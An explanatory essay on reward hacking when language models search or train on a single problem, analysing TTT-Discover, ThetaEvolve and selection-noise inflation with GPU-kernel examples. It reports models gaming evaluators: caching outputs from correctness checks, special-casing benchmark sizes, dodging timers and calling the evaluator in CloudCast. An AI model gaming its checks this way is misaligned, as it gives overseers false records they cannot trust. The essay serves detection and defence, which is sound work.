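# Reward exploitation when a model is trained on a single problem at test time

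## What is being optimised, and what counts as exploiting the reward

Reward hacking occurs when a system optimises a score without achieving what its designers wanted the score to measure. In one well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game circled to collect bonus items instead of following the race track. The problem takes a special form when a language model makes thousands of attempts at one hard problem, guided only by an automatic score, and in some systems continues training as it works. If such a run produces a record-breaking solution, someone has to check whether the record is real or comes from exploiting the score.

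A competition held by GPU MODE, an online community for people who program graphics processors (GPUs), shows the parts of such a run. Competitors wrote a kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU, for TriMul, an operation that the protein-structure system AlphaFold relies on. The fastest correct kernel won. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) later gave the same problem to a language model in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*.

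The model reads a description of the task, often together with an earlier kernel, and writes reasoning followed by code. One attempt, from prompt to scored solution, is called a rollout. The policy is the model viewed as a rule for producing candidate solutions, and it depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A separate program, the evaluator, checks the kernel's output against a reference program's, times the kernel on a fixed set of input sizes, and returns a single number, the scalar reward. For TriMul, the reward is inversely proportional to the geometric mean of the running times. A kernel that fails the correctness check or runs out of time gets zero.

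The intended goal is a kernel that computes TriMul correctly and quickly wherever people use it. The evaluator checks only whether the kernel's output matches the expected output within a tolerance on some test inputs, and how fast it runs on a few input sizes.

### Three ways to spend compute on one problem

Developers usually train a model and fix its weights before using it. In test-time training, the model instead learns from the problem it has to solve. Yuksekgonul and colleagues define the term as any training on a learning problem built from the individual test case. Test-time training is one of three ways to spend a large budget on a single problem.

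The simplest method is best-of-N. The model generates N independent rollouts from the same prompt, and the person running it keeps the solution with the highest reward.

In a frozen-model search the weights also stay fixed, but the prompts change. The system stores earlier solutions, picks promising ones and prompts the model to improve them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this type. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) used a minimal version that keeps only the best kernel so far, prompts the model to revise it, and replaces it only if the revision scores higher.

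A weight-updating run also trains the policy, adjusting its weights after each batch of rollouts to make solutions like those that scored well more likely. TTT-Discover, the method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, runs 50 steps of 512 rollouts each, 25,600 in all, and costs about $500 per problem. *HarnessTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed design that uses the reward to train a second model, which writes instructions and tools for a solver whose weights never change.

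The choice of method affects what happens after the model finds an exploit. In best-of-N, the exploit may be selected as the final answer, but it doesn't affect later attempts. In a frozen-model search, it can become the parent of new attempts, and *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one solution with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and spread its exploit through the stored solutions. A run that updates weights could also build the exploit into the policy. Most documented exploits come from frozen-model searches, so they are only indirect evidence about runs that update weights.

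### What changes when there is only one problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses reward to train a policy that people will use repeatedly, so the policy's average performance matters. A single-problem run produces one solution, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that its policy may have a very low average reward so long as it beats the record once. They define a discovery as a solution *s* with R(*s*) > r_sota, where R is the reward and r_sota is the reward of the best known solution. Because this definition depends only on the reward, an exploit that beats the record also counts as a discovery, which is one reason the outside reviews they commissioned matter.

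Rare exploits matter much more when the objective is the maximum reward instead of the average. If one rollout in 10,000 contains an exploit worth ten times the reward of an honest solution, the exploit raises the average reward by about 0.09%, too little to notice. But the chance that at least one exploit appears among 25,600 independent rollouts is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^25,600, or about 92%, and any exploit that appears sets the maximum reward.

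Training on many problems normally gives some protection against reward exploitation. A trick that depends on a quirk of one evaluator earns no reward on the other tasks, and it fails when somebody tests the policy on new ones. A single-problem run has no other tasks, so the trick is never tested on a case where it fails unless somebody adds a held-out check, meaning a test on cases that gave the run no feedback.

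### From reward hacking to a single exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a proxy reward, which the system optimises, with a true reward, which expresses what people want. Write J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) for the average rewards that a policy π earns under each. The two rewards are "hackable" if there are policies π and π′ such that

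J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans only the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal can occur, so a reward can be incomplete, in this case by omitting the kitchen, and still be harmless.

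A proxy reward is rarely unhackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all randomised policies, a proxy that distinguishes between policies at all is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, unless the true reward is constant. For any finite set of policies, useful proxies exist that are imperfect but unhackable. Even a hackable proxy may not be exploited, because searches may fail to find a flaw in the evaluator for years.

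We can apply this to a single solution *s* by treating it as a policy that always outputs *s*. The two averages then become the reward R(*s*) and the value V(*s*) for the intended goal. Translated literally, a new solution *s*′ hacks the reward if R(*s*′) > R(*s*) while V(*s*′) < V(*s*). The natural choice for *s* is the previous best solution. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) similarly counts an optimised policy as reward hacking if its true reward is lower than that of a chosen base policy.

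This is too narrow for records. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of GPU kernels, lists kernels that moved their work onto a processing queue the timer did not cover. Such a kernel might be exactly as fast as the old one, in which case V has not fallen but the record is still false. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) avoids the comparison by judging each response separately. In its setting the evaluator only accepts or rejects, and a hack is an incorrect response that the evaluator accepts.

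Extending their idea to continuous rewards gives the definition that suits a single-problem run: an exploit is a solution that earns a high reward because of a flaw in the evaluator rather than because it serves the intended goal. A tester can check for this by fixing the flaw and scoring the solution again. If the solution no longer beats the previous best, it was an exploit. If half the gain survives, the solution combined a real improvement with a trick. This check requires information from outside the run. Moya and colleagues proved that when the evaluator is the only source of feedback, a complete training record looks statistically the same whether or not the accepted responses include hacks.

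### Five explanations for a record score

An exploit is one of at least five things that can produce a new best score.

| Explanation | Example | Same cases, measured again | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | In Gallego's runs, kernels for one cryptographic task gained 4.8 to 27 times in speed, even with arithmetic in a different number system | Gain remains | Gain remains |
| Exploit | *SOL-ExecBench* describes kernels that compute a result once, during the correctness check, and return a stored copy when timed | Gain remains until someone mends the evaluator | Depends on the flaw |
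| Overfitting | In Gallego's runs, a kernel tuned to evenly spread data was 6.87 times faster there and 1.02 times faster on uneven data | Gain remains | Gain shrinks or disappears |
| Lucky measurement | A kernel sets a record through one unusually fast timing | Gain disappears | No gain to expect |
| Real improvement without room to show | In Gallego's runs, a wave-simulation kernel gained 1.26 times on a small grid and nothing on a larger one, where old and new kernels both ran at 97% of the hardware's limit | Gain remains | No gain visible |

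Luck is the easiest explanation to rule out. Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed each of their finalist kernels three more times and submitted the one with the best average time.

The other explanations are harder to separate because they share symptoms. Gallego ran frozen-model searches with three commercial models and examined 53 kernels that had beaten their starting point by at least 5%. Sixteen failed to carry the gain over to a held-out case. He classed eleven of these as gamed, three as overfitted and two as harmless cases without headroom. Passing the check was not conclusive either. Four other kernels passed because the task description had disclosed the held-out case and the model had written a special branch for it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of how scores and safety measures diverge from their targets, makes the general point that a symptom alone does not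 identify the mechanism behind it.

The distinction between exploiting and overfitting is the least clear, since an evaluator with too few cases is itself flawed in a sense. Gallego bases it on whether a kernel treats the permitted parameters unequally. His tasks asked for kernels that handle any permitted parameters. A typical gamed kernel checks whether a parameter has the value used in the benchmark, runs highly tuned code if so, and otherwise falls back on slow code. Listing the possible values is fine in itself. One kernel sent both possible data widths through the same tuned routine and ran 17.3 times faster on the measured cases and 17.5 times faster on the held-out one. But Gallego also classes as gamed a kernel that others could reasonably call overfitted. It did not check for the benchmark's value, but its rewritten subroutine suited the measured mode and ran at a third of the original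 speed in the other.

### Two hard cases

The fastest TriMul kernel from TTT-Discover, which updates the model's weights during the run, stores intermediate values in 16 bits and the final output in 32. Using 16 bits saves time but loses accuracy. The competition's organisers called the choice "fully aligned with the problem definition and defined tolerances", but added that it could cause numerical instability in full workloads.

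Benchmark designers disagree about whether lowering numerical precision to gain speed counts as an exploit. *SOL-ExecBench* lists "precision downgrade" among its exploits but permits it when the data types of input and output match and the result meets tight tolerances. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) calls it "partially defensible". *Omokage* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tests coding agents on GPU programs, is more permissive. It treats the agents' unprompted use of narrower number formats as legitimate as long as the results still agree with a more precise reference.

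Under this definition, whether a kernel is an exploit depends on whether the tolerance reflects what users need. If it does, a kernel that uses all of it still serves the intended goal, and the TriMul kernel is a real improvement with a caveat. But a tolerance can also be meaningless. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes a task whose correct outputs are each about 0.0000025, while the test accepts errors of up to 0.01, so an array of zeros would pass. A kernel that gains speed from that allowance is an exploit, even though it too stays within the stated rules. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) proposes distinguishing such cases by running the kernel inside the complete system and checking whether the later computation tolerates the deviation.

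The other hard case is a public biology benchmark for methods that clean noisy measurements of gene activity in single cells. It scores each method by comparing the cleaned data with molecules held back from the same dataset. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that TTT-Discover's winning method includes steps that "directly optimize the benchmark metric". The metric measures error on a logarithmic scale, and the method's last steps smooth the data on a logarithmic scale. A comment in the code describes its settings as "heavily tuned for MSE", the mean squared error that served as the reward.

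The prompt included the metric and specified this error as the reward, subject to a limit on a second measure. The method also improved the score on two datasets that were not used in training, so it had not just fitted one dataset. This is a real improvement if the intended goal is a lower error, but nobody knows yet whether it leads to better biology. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the method, wrote that it needed further evaluation on biologically relevant tasks. Aiming at the metric is not enough to make a solution an exploit; someone would have to show that the lower error comes from a defect in the metric and that the solution does not describe the cells any better.

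### Why intent is left out

These judgements don't depend on what the model was trying to do. The definition from Skalse and colleagues refers only to two rankings of policies. Exploits also arise with little sign of a plan. The kernels that passed the loose tolerance in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* came from ordinary sampling, with no optimisation pressure. Gallego never prompted his models to cheat, and attributes the gaming to selection alone, "without requiring intent". The evidence about intent is mixed. One model wrote that its fast path was for "the benchmark case", while ten rounds of reasoning behind the rewritten subroutine never mentioned the neglected mode. Both kernels were slower than the original on the held-out case, so a user would have the same reason to reject either.

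Judging exploitation by intent can also hide errors. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) had two language models inspect 453 fast kernels that had survived stricter tests. Both models flagged the same 6, of which 4 proved to be hacks and 2 legitimate specialisation. One model flagged another 34 that the other did not, mostly for mishandling special cases such as NaN, the marker for an invalid number. The paper treats these as arguable correctness issues, not intentional exploitation. But if a kernel is faster because it leaves out NaN handling, and the intended goal includes NaN handling, its record is false regardless of why the model wrote it that way.

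## How a single-problem training run works, and what it does with an exploit

A single-problem run treats an exploit like any other solution with a high reward. TTT-Discover uses high rewards to choose which rollouts to reinforce, which solutions later rollouts start from, and which solution becomes the final answer, so it can favor an exploit in all three choices.

### One step of TTT-Discover

TTT-Discover keeps a buffer of past solutions, which at first holds only an empty solution, a set of random constructions or an existing program. At each step, a selection rule picks eight solutions from the buffer, and the policy makes 64 attempts to improve each one, for a total of 512 rollouts.

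The prompt for a rollout contains the task description, the code of the earlier solution, its score and a target to beat. It often also shows how the evaluator works. For two of the mathematical problems, which ask for a step function that proves a bound, Yuksekgonul and colleagues put the evaluator's source code in the prompt. Their TriMul prompt lists the exact test cases for correctness and speed. A model with this information could find a flaw in the evaluator by reading the prompt rather than by chance.

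The evaluator scores all 512 solutions, and the best two from each group of 64 go into the buffer. The run then makes one gradient step, which adjusts the weights using the whole batch. The model is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Training uses LoRA, a technique that changes only a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights fixed. After 50 steps the run returns the solution with the highest reward. The cost estimate of about $500 assumes an average rollout has a prompt of 3,000 tokens (word fragments) and an answer of 16,000.

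The loop has no step where a person inspects the solutions. In *TTT-Discover*, the software package that Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues released, the user writes the reward function, and training uses whatever number it returns.

### The training objective

Yuksekgonul and colleagues explain with a kernel example why maximising the average reward suits record-hunting badly. If the record is 2,000 microseconds, a kernel that takes 1,900 may need a breakthrough, yet it earns almost the same reward as one that merely matches the record. They therefore maximise an "entropic" objective:

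J = E_s[ log E_a[ exp(β(s) · R(s, a)) ] ]

Here *s* is a starting solution, *a* is a rollout from it, and R(s, a) is the reward of the solution the rollout produces. When the positive number β is close to zero, maximising J amounts to maximising the average reward. As β grows, the highest rewards count for more, and in the limit only the maximum matters.

The gradient of this objective gives each rollout a weight:

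w(a) = exp(β · R(s, a)) / E[exp(β · R(s, a))]

The weights average 1, so subtracting 1 shows whether a rollout did better or worse than its group on this exponential scale. The result, after a further correction, is the rollout's advantage:

A(a) = w(a) − 1 − λ · log(π_θ(a|s) / π_θ0(a|s))

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. The last term, the KL penalty, reduces the advantage of rollouts that are more likely under the trained policy π_θ than under the original policy π_θ0, which keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. The coefficient λ is 0.1 for most problems and 0.01 for programming contests.

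Choosing β is difficult. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) had used an objective of this kind with a constant β, comparing 0, 2, 4 and 8. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had trouble finding a constant that worked across tasks. A large β made training unstable early in the run, and a small one left almost no signal late in the run, when improvements are tiny.

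Their solution is to set β separately for each group. Suppose we share out probability among the 64 rollouts in proportion to exp(βR), so that rollout *n* gets the share q_n. At β = 0 every rollout has a share of 1/64, and as β rises the best rollouts take more. The rule raises β until the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from equal shares, a measure of how concentrated the shares have become, reaches a fixed budget:

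KL = Σ q_n · log(64 · q_n) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

For comparison, sharing all the probability equally among half of the rollouts also gives exactly ln 2.

### What one exploit does to the gradient

In an example group of 64 rollouts, 62 score 1.0, one legitimate improvement scores 1.1 and one exploit scores 3.0. If the task is to write a kernel, the exploit appears to be three times as fast as the ordinary solutions. We leave out the KL penalty for now.

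With a constant β of 2, the exponentiated rewards are 7.39 for an ordinary rollout, 9.03 for the honest improvement and 403.4 for the exploit. Their average over the group is 13.6, so the exploit's weight is 403.4 / 13.6, or about 29.7, and the honest improvement's is 9.03 / 13.6, or about 0.66. The honest improvement therefore has an advantage of −0.34, and training makes it less likely even though it scored higher than every rollout except the exploit. If the exploit had scored 1.0 like the rest, the honest improvement's advantage would have been +0.22.

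The table repeats the calculation for the other two training rules. The rows use different scales, so only the signs and the proportions within a row are comparable.

| Training rule | Exploit | Honest improvement | Each ordinary rollout | Honest improvement with no exploit in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | +1.97 | +0.07 | −0.03 | +0.10 |
| Entropic, constant β = 2 | +28.7 | −0.34 | −0.46 | +0.22 |
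| Entropic, adaptive β | +19.1 | −0.18 | −0.30 | +19.1 |

Under the average-reward rule, the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean of 1.03. The exploit still has the largest advantage, but the honest improvement keeps a positive one.

The adaptive rule lowers β to about 1.68 in this group, which cuts the exploit's weight from 29.7 to about 20. The honest improvement still ends up with a negative advantage. It also loses far more to the exploit than it does with a constant β, because without the exploit the rule would have raised β to about 33.6 and given the honest improvement a weight of about 20.

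This happens because the KL budget fixes how much a single leading rollout can gain, regardless of the size of its lead. An exploit that scores 300 gets about the same weight as one that scores 3. This limit on the damage matters more in practice than the table suggests, because TTT-Discover divides each rollout's exponentiated reward by the average of the other 63. Calculated that way, the exploit's weight is about 54 with β = 2 and about 29 with the adaptive rule. If the exploit scored 10, the adaptive rule would keep its weight at about 29, but with β = 2 the weight would exceed 65 million and the rollout would far outweigh the other seven groups in the batch.

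But the rule reinforces small exploits almost as strongly. If the exploit scores 1.2 instead of 3.0, its advantage is still about +18. The honest improvement's advantage is higher in that case, at about +2.6. It turns negative only when the exploit's lead over the ordinary rollouts is more than about nine times the honest improvement's lead. Small exploits therefore do less harm to honest improvements, but a person reading the scores has less reason to suspect a small exploit.

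The problem gets worse if the exploit spreads. If eight rollouts score 3.0 with the exploit in a group that also contains the honest improvement, each of the eight has a weight of about 5. Together they hold 63% of the total weight, and the honest improvement's advantage falls to about −0.5. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CURIO*, reimplemented this training rule as a baseline and note that the budget of ln 2 is not always attainable. It cannot be reached once more than half the group ties for the top score. When all 64 rewards are equal, their implementation drops the group. A group in which every rollout uses the same exploit to the same effect would therefore contribute nothing to the update, so it could not help make the exploit less common.

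The KL penalty does little to change this. Feng and colleagues apply it token by token, adjusting each token's advantage by how far its log-ratio is from the batch average. With λ = 0.1, a token's log-ratio would have to be about 190 above that average to cancel an advantage of +19, far beyond any realistic value. The penalty slows the policy's overall drift, but it slows drift towards good solutions in the same way.

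It is less clear how quickly repeated updates concentrate the policy on one kind of solution. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, ran TTT-Discover on a small scale, with an 8-billion-parameter model and 64 rollouts per step. They sorted the correct solutions to four mathematical problems by type of algorithm, and the variety of types shrank on every problem. Feng and colleagues compared program texts over runs of 50 steps and found no steady decline in diversity. On one problem, their diversity measure fell from 290 in the early steps to 206 late in the run, then rose to 331 at the end. Programs can differ in text while using the same algorithm, so both results may be right. Neither team looked for exploits, and the arithmetic above shows which way the gradient pushes but not how fast an exploit would take over a real run.

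### What it does to the choice of starting solutions

The buffer gives an exploit another way to spread. TTT-Discover ranks possible starting solutions with a rule called PUCT, adapted from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero:

score(s) = Q(s) + c · (R_max − R_min) · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the highest reward among the solutions the policy has produced directly from *s*, not counting their descendants. If no rollout has started from *s* yet, Q(s) is the reward of *s* itself. The rest of the formula is a bonus for solutions that have seldom been used as starting points. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the buffer, n(s) counts how often *s* or any of its descendants has served as a starting point, and T is the total number of starting points used so far. R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards in the buffer, and the constant c is 1.

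AlphaZero uses an average for Q, while TTT-Discover uses the maximum. In the group of 64 above, the exploit raises the average reward only from 1.00 to 1.03, but raises the maximum from 1.1 to 3.0. Both the exploit and the solution it came from now have a Q of 3.0.

The bonus is too small to make up for that. Suppose the exploit appears after ten steps, when the run has used 80 starting points and the buffer holds 160 solutions with rewards from 0 to 3.0. If the honest improvement ranks second and no rollout has started from it yet, its bonus is about 0.33, which brings its score to 1.43, less than half of the exploit's.

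The rule slows the spread by excluding a chosen solution's ancestors and descendants from the same step, so in the step after its discovery the exploit takes only one of the eight places. The exploit's code then appears in the prompts of 64 rollouts. If the two best results keep the exploit, both enter the buffer, and the rule can choose both in the next step because neither descends from the other. In the fastest case, where every stored descendant keeps the exploit and scores at least as well, the exploit would hold one place, then two, then four, and all eight by the fourth step after its discovery.

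The buffer stores at most two solutions from each group. In the example, it keeps the exploit and the honest improvement, so the run can still return to the honest one. If two rollouts in the group had used the exploit, the honest improvement would have been lost. The buffer also has an overall limit of 1,000 solutions, but this has little effect, since 50 steps with eight groups each add at most 800.

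### What it does to the final answer

An exploit that outscores every other solution becomes the answer, even if it first appears in the last step and has no effect on training. The legitimate improvement at 1.1 would stay in the buffer, where someone who rejected the top solution could still find it. But if the exploit has spread, the next-best solutions may well use it too.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed the 20 best TriMul kernels again with the same evaluator they used in training, so this check would not have exposed an exploit. Their procedure for programming contests offers more protection, because they submitted the three best programs to the contest's official website, which scored them on hidden test cases.

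### How ThetaEvolve differs

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes another weight-updating run, whose handling of rewards differs in ways that affect exploits. Each step takes 32 starting programs and makes 16 attempts to improve each, again giving 512 rollouts. Training uses GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, without a KL penalty. In its standard form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. This division has a similar effect to the adaptive β, because a single leading rollout in a group of 16 gets an advantage of just under 4, whatever the size of its lead.

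ThetaEvolve can also reshape the reward before training. Wang and colleagues introduced this because on some problems all good solutions score within a narrow range, such as 0.90 to 0.96, which gives a weak training signal. For each problem they choose an upper limit U and a lower limit L by hand. For a problem where lower scores *x* are better, the reward is

3 · [clip((U − x) / (U − L), 0, 1)]^α

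where "clip" replaces values below 0 by 0 and values above 1 by 1. For one of the autocorrelation problems, in which lower bounds are better, they used U = 3.2, L = 1.4557 and α = 3 with their larger model.

The clipping limits the reward for an extremely good score. Suppose that in a group of 16, fourteen rollouts reach a bound of 1.55, one honest improvement reaches 1.50 and one exploit reports an impossible 0.5. Their shaped rewards are 2.54, 2.78 and 3.00 respectively. The average is 2.58, so the honest improvement keeps a positive advantage. Without the clipping, the exploit would receive 11.1, which would raise the average to 3.09 and leave the honest improvement below average.

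This protection depends on someone knowing in advance which scores are implausible. An exploit that reports a score of 1.45 also earns a reward of 3.00, as does a real solution with that score. The shaping applies only to the training reward, and the database that supplies starting programs still ranks them by their original scores and by measures of diversity.

Another feature, the lazy penalty, gives a negative reward to any program that is the same as one already in the database, apart from comments. Without it, the model could earn a high reward by repeating the best program so far. A rewritten version of a stored exploit still gets full reward. Fixed penalties also apply to answers without usable code, programs that crash and solutions that fail the validity checks. These penalties catch only what the checks already cover. Wang and colleagues list "an unhackable evaluator" among the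 things people must prepare before such a search begins.

Database size may also matter. ThetaEvolve stores up to 10,000 programs, while OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, stores 70 by default. Wang and colleagues found that runs with a small database progressed faster at first, because high-scoring programs were supplied more often, but that a large database worked better in long runs. Since a large database supplies high-scoring programs less often, an exploit should spread through it more slowly, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

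### What remains when the weights are frozen

In a frozen-model search, an exploit can still spread through the stored solutions and become the final answer. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports a case from a search with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The CloudCast task was to write a scheduling algorithm for cloud computing. Some programs instead inspected the chain of function calls that had started them, located the evaluation functions, and used them to test several candidates and return the best. Real solutions reached a score of about 0.01, while these programs typically exceeded 0.015. The researchers noticed the exploit by reading programs and afterwards discarded every CloudCast solution that scored above 0.015.

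This kind of cut-off works only if no real solution can score that high, and ThetaEvolve's clipping has the same weakness. Whether calling the evaluator counts as an exploit depends on the task. The prompt for TTT-Discover's autocorrelation problems explicitly allows programs to call the evaluation function as often as they like. The result is a mathematical construction, and it doesn't matter how the program found it. In CloudCast the result is the algorithm itself, so a program that searches with the evaluator's help has avoided the task.

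Cleaning up after an exploit is harder when the weights have changed. In a frozen-model search, somebody can delete the exploit and its descendants from the buffer and continue. In a weight-updating run, the policy may still be more likely to produce the exploit after that deletion. Wang and colleagues showed that training leaves lasting changes of this general kind. They took a model from step 150 of a circle-packing run and used it in a new search without further training. Its solutions improved faster than the original model's, on circle packing and on problems it had not trained on. They measured useful skills rather than exploits, but the safe course after finding an exploit is to clean the buffer and restore the weights from before the exploit appeared. HarnessTTT, which trains a second model to guide a frozen solver, includes a critic because, as Ma and colleagues point out, a higher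 score may come from a flaw in the evaluation.

### How strong the optimisation is

To see which parts of TTT-Discover matter, Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time on the TriMul problem. Every variant had the same rollout budget. The table gives the running time of each variant's best kernel on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, as measured by the researchers' own evaluator. The best human kernel took 1,371 microseconds.

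| Training | Choice of starting solution | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive β | PUCT | 1,203 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | Simple rule with 10% random choices | 1,329 |
| Entropic, constant β = 2 | PUCT | 1,484 |
| Average reward | PUCT | 1,986 |
| None | PUCT | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | Always from scratch | 5,274 |
| Average reward | Always from scratch | 5,329 |
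| None (best-of-N) | Always from scratch | 5,352 |

Reusing earlier solutions makes the largest difference, cutting the best time from 5,352 to 2,061 microseconds without any training. Training with the full method brings it down to 1,203. Training without reuse achieves almost nothing, and training on the average reward adds little to reuse. These results come from one problem, and the researchers say that more tuning might improve the weaker variants.

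These times measure how strongly each variant optimises the reward, but not how often it exploits the evaluator, because nobody counted exploits by variant. A method that is better at finding fast kernels may also be better at finding flaws in the timing, but if a flaw is easy to find, best-of-N could find it just as readily. The table suggests that much of a method's ability to optimise the reward comes from how it chooses starting solutions. Frozen-model searches also choose starting solutions, so their exploits are more relevant to weight-updating runs than the difference in training might suggest.

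## Estimating how far a score can rise without a better solution

The best score in a long run can rise even if no solution gets better. People can estimate part of this inflation before the run starts, because it depends on how noisy each measurement is, how well the reward tracks the intended goal among the highest-scoring solutions, and how many test cases the evaluator has.

### Selection from noise

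Suppose a run produces 25,600 kernels that are all exactly as fast as the human record for TriMul, 1,371 microseconds. Each timing has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1%, about 14 microseconds. The best measured time then comes from the kernel whose error lowers its timing the most.

The size of this luck follows from a standard result, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) restates. The expected maximum of N standard normal variables is at most √(2 ln N), and it is close to that limit when N is large. For N = 25,600, the limit is 4.51 and the expected maximum is about 4.08. The best kernel would therefore look about 4.1% faster than it is, and the run would report a record of 1,315 microseconds without any real improvement.

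| Rollouts | Expected luck of the winner, in standard deviations | Best time reported (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1,337 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1,327 |
| 25,600 | 4.08 | 1,315 |

The score inflation due to luck is proportional to the noise but grows only slowly with the number of rollouts. Averaging four timings per kernel halves the inflation, while cutting the run from 25,600 rollouts to 1,000 reduces it by only a fifth.

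The same arithmetic can test whether luck explains a reported record. TTT-Discover's record TriMul kernel took about 1,161 microseconds, which is 210 microseconds less than the human record and also less than the 1,203 in the comparison of variants. Luck alone could explain the 210-microsecond gap only if the timing error were about 3.75% and all 25,600 kernels already matched the human record. Timing error can be much smaller than that: in Gallego's benchmark, which takes the median of three repetitions of ten timings, scores varied by less than 1% on tasks limited by computation.

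Timing the winner again removes the bias, because the error in the new timing did not affect which kernel won. In the example, the expected second timing is 1,371 microseconds. Some bias returns if the new timings are also used to choose the winner. Suppose someone times the 20 best kernels three more times each, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did, and picks the one with the best average. Averaging three timings reduces the noise to 0.58%, and the expected maximum of 20 standard normal variables is 1.87, so the winning average is still about 1.1% too fast if the 20 kernels are equally good. Timing the winner once more after the choice is made removes this bias.

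Real candidates are not equally good, and then part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. If the true values have standard deviation *s*, the measurement errors have standard deviation *e*, and both are normal, the winner's score overstates its true value on average by

κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is the expected maximum from the table. With 1% noise and true speeds that also vary by 1%, the winner looks 5.8% faster than the average kernel, and half of that lead is real. If true speeds vary by 3%, it looks 12.9% faster and 11.6 points of the lead are real.

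These figures assume that errors are normal and independent. If the errors instead follow a Laplace distribution, which is also symmetric but has more extreme values, the best of 25,600 equally fast kernels looks about 7.1% too fast instead of 4.1%. Errors are not independent if, for example, the GPU runs cool during the whole search. Every kernel then speeds up alike, so no candidate gains an advantage over another, but all of them look better than a record timed on another day.

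A lucky measurement can also hold back a search that compares new solutions with stored ones. A kernel that entered the buffer with a measured time 4% too low keeps that score, and a later kernel that is really 2% faster will usually rank below it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. They saw a pattern consistent with it but did not isolate the cause.

### When more selection makes the solution worse

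Repeated measurement does not help if the reward itself departs from the intended goal. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, for methods that draw several answers from a fixed policy and select one by a proxy reward. Each method has a setting that controls how hard it selects, such as N in best-of-N. Inference-time reward hacking, as they define it, occurs when raising this setting past some threshold makes the expected true reward lower than it was at the threshold, while the expected proxy reward keeps rising.

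For best-of-N the calculation needs only ranks. Let *u* be the share of the policy's ordinary solutions that score below a given solution, so that *u* runs from 0 to 1. The rank of the winner among N independent rollouts has density N·u^(N−1), and if r_true(u) is the average true reward at rank *u*, then

expected true reward = ∫ r_true(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

As N grows, the density concentrates near 1. At N = 25,600, the winner comes from the top 0.0027% of the policy's solutions half the time, so only the true quality of those rare solutions matters.

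Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the danger with a proxy reward equal to *u* and a true reward proportional to u^12·(1 − u), scaled to have a maximum of 1. The two rewards agree over most of the range, since the true reward rises until *u* is about 0.92, and then it falls to zero. The integral has a simple solution here, which gives these values:

| N | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
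|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.033 |
| 25,600 | 0.99996 | 0.0013 |

Someone who watched only the proxy would see steady progress down the whole table.

Under their main theorem, if raising a method's setting always shifts probability towards higher proxy scores, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

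As stated, the theorem is too strong. Take a true reward of u − u^30 + u^1000, which is bounded and never negative, as the theorem requires. The expected true reward under best-of-N is then

N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 30) + N/(N + 1000).

The best-of-N curve rises to 0.70 at N = 6, falls to 0.29 near N = 168 and reaches 0.96 at N = 25,600, so it turns twice. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved a version that avoids this problem, in which the best-of-N curve can have no more turning points than the curve of true reward against rank. A single peak is therefore certain only if true reward has a single peak as rank increases.

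### How HedgeTune chooses N

When there is one peak, the best N is the one at which a small increase neither helps nor hurts. HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose, finds it from a sample of solutions for which both the proxy reward and the true reward are known. It replaces the proxy rewards by their ranks and then searches for the N that satisfies

∫ r_true(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0.

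The factor 1 + N ln u is positive for ranks above e^(−1/N) and negative for ranks below it. Raising N moves probability from the lower ranks to the higher ones, and the equation holds when the true reward gained at the higher ranks equals the true reward lost at the lower ranks. In the example, the solution is N = √156, about 12.5, and N = 12 and N = 13 are equally good.

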